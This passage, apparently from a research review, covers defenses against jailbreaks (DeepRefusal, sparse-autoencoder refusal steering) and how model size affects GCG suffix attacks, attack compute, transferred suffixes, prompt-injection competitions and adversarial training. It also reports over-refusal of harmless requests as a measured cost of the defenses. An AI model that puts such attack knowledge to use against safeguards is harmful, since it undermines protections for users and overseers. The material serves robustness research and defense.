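|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (recovery examples only) | 50 | 3.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 34 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 22 | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.0 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

More suppression made the model more resistant to GCG but also made it refuse more harmless requests. Increasing suppression from 0.3 to 0.5 gave the best tradeoff, lowering GCG's success rate by 20 points and raising over-refusal by 5 points. DeepRefusal lowered Llama 3's MT-Bench score from 6.89 to 5.94, although ordinary refusal training had already lowered it to 6.27.

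Recovery examples and suppression worked much better together than separately. GCG succeeded on 62% of requests with neither, 50% with either one alone, and 2% with both. However, Yu and colleagues got a clear benefit from suppression without recovery examples, so the combination isn't always necessary.

DeepRefusal also worked on the other models, with GCG success rates of 6% on Llama 2 Chat, 8% on Mistral and 0% on Gemma. With circuit breakers, the rate on Llama 2 Chat was 24%. However, requests disguised as programming tasks still succeeded 73.5% of the time against DeepRefusal on Mistral.

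These results add to the conflicting evidence about ordinary refusal training. On the Llama 3 8B chat model, Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sharply lowered GCG's success rate, Yu and colleagues found that it made almost no difference, and Xie and colleagues found that it raised the rate from 24% to 62%. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the model away from harmful responses, which could explain part of the difference. Knowing only that a model had more refusal training is evidently not enough to predict how it will do against GCG.

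### Steering refusal features

A developer can also strengthen refusal while the model runs, without retraining it. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) did this with Phi-3 Mini. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 24,576 features, with 32 active for each token.

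The researchers looked for features connected with refusal by recording which ones were active while the model refused a single harmful request, which left fewer than 100 candidates. They raised the activation of each candidate separately, chose the feature that most consistently increased refusals, and held it at a fixed value of 10 or 12 for every prompt.

| Measure | No steering (%) | Feature at 10 (%) | Feature at 12 (%) |
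|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Multi-turn attack success | 55.9 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| General knowledge score | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics score | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

The rise in refusals of harmless requests is unsurprising, but the loss of knowledge and mathematical ability is harder to explain. The model didn't refuse any of the test questions but answered more of them wrongly, so the feature must also affect processing unrelated to refusal. Arditi and colleagues' strengthened direction was similarly indiscriminate, since it made the model refuse the question about yoga.

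Retraining lets the model adapt to a defense, and it can include a loss that protects ordinary behavior. A fixed change at run time allows neither, which may be why it lowers scores on standard tests much more than circuit breakers or training under suppression do.

O'Brien and colleagues did not test GCG. Holding a refusal feature at a high value might make it harder for a suffix to suppress refusal, but an attacker could search for suffixes that work with the steering switched on. Even against the multi-turn attacks, a simple instruction to consider safety did slightly better than the stronger steering. With the instruction, the average attack success rate was 29.4%, and the knowledge and mathematics scores were almost unchanged.

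## Model size

Developers often release a model in several sizes, measured by the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The claim that larger models are more robust can mean that attacks succeed on them less often, that attacks on them take more compute, or that they benefit more from safety training. Attacks on larger models do take more compute, because each step of GCG runs the target model many times. The evidence for the other two claims is mixed.

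### Size without safety training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested the widest range of sizes. Their Pythia models ran from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and were all pretrained on the same data, about 300 billion tokens, so they differ in little besides size. The researchers also tested Qwen2.5 models, whose training is less well documented, at sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

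Very small models can't answer questions well enough for a test of refusals, so most of the experiments used classifiers. The researchers fine-tuned each Pythia model on six tasks:

- detecting spam
- judging whether a film review is positive
- picking the more helpful of two conversations
- picking the more harmless of two conversations
- checking whether two passwords match
- saying which of two words is longer

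The Qwen2.5 models did the first four. For each input that a model had classified correctly, GCG searched for a ten-token suffix that would change the model's answer.

Larger Pythia models were often harder to fool, but not on every task. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On word length, size made no difference. In Qwen2.5, size helped somewhat on film reviews and harmlessness, didn't help on spam, and had no clear benefit on helpfulness. Size alone therefore doesn't reliably protect a model, even when the pretraining data stay the same.

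The trend was cleaner on the one generative task, where GCG succeeded less often against larger models. Howe and colleagues asked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 harmful questions and ran GCG on the ones each model refused. They suggest that the trend arose because the chat models had been through safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently. They did not test this by training the chat models themselves. The task also differs from the others because obtaining a harmful answer is harder than flipping a label.

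### The cost of attacking a larger model

Howe and colleagues found that the attack's success rose smoothly with computation on models of every size. They fitted straight lines to the relation

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b,$$

where $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ the attacker's computation. The fraction on the left is the odds of success. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. With $a=1$, ten times as much computation raises the odds to 10 to 9, or 53%. With $a=0.5$, it raises the success rate only to 26%. Larger models usually had a smaller $a$, so extra computation helped the attacker less, though some combinations of task and attack showed the opposite.

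An attack on a larger model can require more compute because it needs more steps or because each step uses more compute. In the Pythia family, larger models needed more steps to reach the same success rate. In Qwen2.5, models of different sizes needed about the same number of steps, so nearly all of the extra compute came from running a larger model.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three Qwen2.5 chat models and reported a much larger effect. The table gives the average computation per request needed to break half of the HarmBench requests, and the success rate after ten steps, for both GCG and fixed templates.

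| Qwen2.5 model | GCG, compute to 50% risk (TFLOPs) | GCG success (%) | Templates, compute to 50% risk (TFLOPs) | Template success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.0 | 99 | 8.2 | 99 |
| 3B | 173.7 | 81 | 13.4 | 98 |
| 7B | 399.7 | 73 | 22.8 | 94 |

The compute GCG needed rose twentyfold, from 20 TFLOPs for the smallest model to 400 for the largest, which has about 15 times as many parameters. If each step took 15 times as much compute, the same number of steps would take 300 TFLOPs on the largest model, and reaching 400 would take only a third more steps.

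This estimate is slightly too low, because the totals also include the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that uses the same amount of compute whatever the target. The template attack on the smallest model took 8.2 TFLOPs, including at least one check by the judge, so a check can't take much more than 8. (The published average length of the judge's input implies a higher figure, but that would exceed the reported totals.) If the judge takes 8 TFLOPs and prompts are of typical length, a GCG step takes about 21 TFLOPs on the smallest model and 208 on the largest. Each step on the largest model therefore takes about ten times as much compute, and the attack needs about twice as many steps.

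Most of the twentyfold rise therefore comes from running a larger model. Each step takes 10 to 15 times as much compute, which leaves a factor of 1.3 to 2 that could come from the model's own resistance.

The same arithmetic suggests that much of the contrast between GCG and the template attack reflects where each one uses its computation. GCG uses most of it on the target, while the template attack uses most of it on the judge. Ehghaghi and colleagues emphasize that the template attack's total computation rose only 2.8-fold, and they conclude that size protects mainly against computationally intensive attacks. But if a check takes 8 TFLOPs, the template attack also took about twice as many attempts on the largest model.

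The success rates after ten steps are better evidence that the larger models resist more, since every model faced the same number of steps. But part of the fall in success rates from 99% to 73% must come from better refusal of plain requests rather than greater resistance to GCG. Half of the requests had succeeded against the smallest model after roughly one step's worth of computation, before the search could do much. The 0.5-billion-parameter chat model tested by Howe and colleagues refused only 56% of harmful questions without any attack, while the 14-billion-parameter model refused 98%.

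An attacker can also avoid the extra computation a larger model requires by optimizing on a smaller model of the same family. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, suffixes found on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 succeeded in 25% to 36% of attempts on the 32-billion-parameter version. The test included only cases in which the suffix had worked on the smaller model, so the rate for all suffixes would be lower.

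### Fifty-nine small models

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) ran 12 attacks on 59 chat models from 15 families, each with up to 5 billion parameters, and added two larger models for comparison. They measured rank correlations between model size and attack success rate, which run from −1 to 1 and are positive when attacks tend to succeed more often on larger models.

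The correlation between model size and average attack success was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance. It was clearly positive for two attacks, at 0.44 for AutoDAN and 0.50 for an attack that adds an optimized suffix to a long handwritten template. Larger models were easier to break with these attacks, probably because they follow complicated instructions better.

Models trained on more text tended to resist simple attacks better. The correlation between the number of training tokens and attack success was −0.49 for plain harmful requests and −0.52 for PEZ, another method that uses gradients to find a suffix. It was slightly positive and close to zero for the template with a suffix and for a multi-turn attack. Model families trained on more text may also receive more safety training, so these correlations don't establish that the extra text made the models safer.

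All these correlations pool model families with very different training, which could hide an effect of size. The table therefore gives GCG's success rate for models within several families, including the two larger models.

| Family | Parameters | GCG success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1B / 3B | 42.9 / 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B / 1.5B / 3B | 55.7 / 57.1 / 54.3 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B / 1.7B / 4B / 14B | 51.4 / 74.3 / 70.0 / 67.1 |
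| SmolLM2 | 135M / 360M / 1.7B | 31.4 / 58.6 / 72.9 |
| StableLM 2 Chat | 1.6B / 12B | 68.6 / 58.6 |

With only 70 questions, gaps of up to about 16 points could be chance. Even so, the table doesn't show that larger models resist GCG better, and among the SmolLM2 models there is a strong trend for larger ones to resist it less. A model that refuses more plain harmful requests also doesn't necessarily resist GCG much better. The smaller StableLM model complied with 76% of plain harmful requests and the larger one with only 19%, but GCG's success rates against them differed by just ten points.

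Training made a larger difference than size in several comparisons. Wang and colleagues tested three 1.5-billion-parameter models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or closely related models. The average attack success rate was 29% for the ordinary version, but 7% and 2% for the two versions whose training examples included reasoning about safety.

Wang and colleagues also compared models after SFT with versions that then went through DPO. In most cases the DPO versions were 10% to 40% easier to break, which fits what Ehghaghi and colleagues found for Tulu 3. The results for GCG are less consistent. On the 2-billion-parameter MiniCPM, GCG's success rate rose from 13% to 50% with DPO. On two generations of H2O-Danube, it went from 67% to 66% for one and from 69% to 73% for the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that preference data aimed at helpfulness weaken refusals,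 so the effect would depend on the data each developer used.

### Refusal and ability

Between the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, GCG's success rate fell from 99% to 81% in tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues but hardly changed in tests by Wang and colleagues. The two studies used different attack budgets and requests, but the choice of judge may matter more.

A harmful response requires the model not to refuse and to be capable of a relevant answer:

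$$\mathrm{ASR} = P(\text{no refusal}) \times P(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{no refusal}).$$

A larger model can be less likely to answer under attack, but more likely to make sense when it does. Suppose, for example, that an attack gets a small model to answer in 90% of attempts, but only 40% of those answers make sense. The attack's success rate is 36%. If it gets a larger model to answer in 60% of attempts and 90% of those answers make sense, its success rate is 54%, so the larger model scores worse even though it refuses more often.

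Wang and colleagues used the HarmBench judge, which is meant to count any attempt at the harmful task, however clumsy, but not off-topic or garbled responses. The weakest models in their study often stopped addressing the request under complicated attacks. The judge used by Ehghaghi and colleagues had instructions to call a response safe only if it contained no harmful details, so it may have counted more of the small model's poor answers as successful attacks. Running both judges on the same responses would test this explanation.

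A judge that looks only for refusal phrases counts any response without one as a success, which can produce a steep size trend. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) attacked four Gemma 3 models with a faster variant of GCG. The success rate was 100% at 270 million parameters, 58% at 1 billion, 34% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. But the smallest model had become incoherent under attack, so its 100% includes gibberish that contained no refusal. In the study by Wang and colleagues, GCG succeeded on the same model only 34% of the time.

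Cakar and colleagues' own results on Llama 2 Chat show how misleading such a rule can be. Under it, ordinary GCG had a 76% success rate on requests for which the HarmBench judge found no harmful responses, and the rate was 39% even without a suffix. The Gemma 3 results may still reflect a real increase in refusals with model size, but they can't show how much harder it became to obtain a harmful answer.

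Tan, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge direct GCG attacks on three models. The success rate was 63% at 0.5 billion parameters, 40% at 1 billion and 4% at 20 billion. They attribute the fall to larger models' more complex loss landscapes, which would make the search harder. However, the three models come from Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI, and the largest also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so differences in training could account for the entire trend.

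### HarmBench's null result

In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within six model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. GCG's success rate on Qwen2.5 fell by 18 percentage points between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters and by 8 points between 3 and 7 billion. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the larger drop is among models smaller than any in HarmBench, and the smaller drop would be hard to distinguish from chance in HarmBench's tests.

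The length of the search may explain more of the difference. If a larger model needs up to twice as many steps, it will look more resistant after ten steps, but a search of several hundred steps may break both models equally often. Llama 2 Chat fits this pattern, since GCG broke the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions about equally often. A full search on the larger model still takes about ten times as much compute, so size can increase the compute an attack needs without lowering its eventual success rate.

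Only comparisons within one study are informative about the effect of model size, because differences in setup between papers can be several times as large as any size effect in Qwen2.5. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published GCG success rates ranging from 23.7% to 88% for the same model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, on the same benchmark.

### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues also trained their classifiers on GCG attacks. In each round, they generated 200 new attacks against the current model and trained it on 1,000 examples, a mixture of attacked and ordinary ones. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes.

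Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds, so they needed fewer examples. They still needed more computation, because each round takes more on a larger model. The researchers allowed for this by training the largest Pythia model for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60.

Where larger models started out more robust, they kept that lead during training but did not extend it. They may therefore need fewer rounds to reach a target because they start closer to it, even if they improve at the same rate as smaller models. The claim that larger models gain more from safety training is only partly right, at least for this kind of training.

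Size helped most when the attack differed slightly from the training attacks. The researchers trained the models on attack strings at the end of the input, then ran GCG with the string placed 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably benefited from the training when the string was at the beginning, but the researchers ran that test only once per model because it took a lot of compute.

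Larger models had no such advantage when the attack changed in other ways. Training against GCG also protected models against BEAST, a weaker attack, and the benefit did not depend on size. Training on random strings improved resistance to GCG more in small models than in large ones. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models had been failing in simple ways that random strings could correct.

Adversarial training can also work well on small chat models. Wang and colleagues trained three models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters against the template with an optimized suffix. The average success rate across 12 attacks fell from 58% to 10%, but the multi-turn attack succeeded about as often as before, and PAIR still succeeded 21% of the time.

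### The balance between attack and defense

Attackers and defenders both benefit from more computation, so Howe and colleagues compared how much each side gains. For each model size, they plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation the defender has spent on adversarial training. With both axes on logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line, which corresponds to

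$$A = c\,D^{s},$$

where $D$ is the defender's computation, $A$ the attacker's and $s$ the slope. With a slope of 1, doubling the defense would double the cost of the attack. The slope was below 1 for every model size they studied.

Suppose the slope is 0.7. If the defender doubles its computation, the attacker needs $2^{0.7}$, or 1.62, times as much to keep the same success rate. An attacker who also doubles has more than enough. The gap widens as both sides keep doubling:

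| Doublings by both sides | Defender's computation | Attacker needs | Attacker has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 1.6× | 2× |
| 5 | 32× | 11× | 32× |
| 10 | 1,024× | 128× | 1,024× |

After ten doublings, the attacker has eight times the computation it needs to keep its success rate at 2%, so the rate rises. Attack outpaced defense in this sense, but the slope does not show which side uses more computation in absolute terms.

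Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender by raising the line, which corresponds to a larger $c$ in the formula. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, a large enough model with adversarial training could take more compute to attack than to defend.

In the example, if a larger model made the attack require ten times as much computation at every level of defense, an attacker who could only just reach 2% before would no longer be able to. But with the slope still at 0.7, the attacker would catch up once both sides had doubled their computation about 11 times, because $2^{0.3\times 11}$ is about 10. To stay ahead, the defender would have to keep enlarging the model or find a training method with a better slope.

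The same balance may not hold for chatbots. The measurements come from classifiers, and the slopes were worse for the defender when the test attack differed from the training attack. However, GCG needs a lot of computation to generate training attacks. The embedding attacks of Xhonneux and colleagues need far less, so they might give the defender more robustness for the same computation. The defender's and attacker's computation also aren't directly comparable, since the defender trains the model once, while $A$ is the computation needed to attack a single input.

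### Larger and newer models

Few researchers have run GCG directly on models with more than 20 billion parameters. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a search for one suffix that works on 25 requests. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, responses averaged 0.05 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 0.03 for the 32-billion-parameter version and 0.29 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

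The search made the two Qwen models begin with the compliant opening it targeted, but they then answered about something else, such as fitness tips. A different target might therefore give a different result. Both scores are so close to zero that the test can't show whether the larger Qwen model is more resistant.

The effect of size is also unclear for attacks written in ordinary language. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success, meaning larger models tended to be more resistant, but with only seven models this is not statistically significant. The exceptions to this trend again suggest that training matters, since attacks succeeded on 62% of requests for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and 31% for a Llama model less than half its size.

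Developers rarely publish the sizes of the leading closed models, so researchers have to use capability as a stand-in. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyzed a public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents with hidden instructions. Within one generation of Claude, the most capable model was the hardest to hijack, with attack success rates of 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. Across models from all developers, the correlation between capability and attack success was weak (−0.31) and could be due to chance. An earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), also found little consistent connection between the two. Neither competition tested GCG, and more capable models may differ in their safety training as well as their size.

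No one appears to have published a size ablation with GCG on current large models. Such a study would need a family of models ranging from about 1 billion parameters to 70 billion or more, with the same pretraining data, safety examples and training stages at every size. The developers would also have to train each size on its own responses or use the same outside source for all of them. Llama 2 Chat doesn't meet this condition because its smaller versions learned from the largest.

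The researchers would then run a full-length direct search on each model. They should report both the number of steps and the computation used, and score refusals separately from the quality of the harmful answers. Repeating the experiment with different amounts of safety data would show whether larger chat models learn more from the same safety examples, as Howe and colleagues suggested to explain the trend in Qwen2.5.
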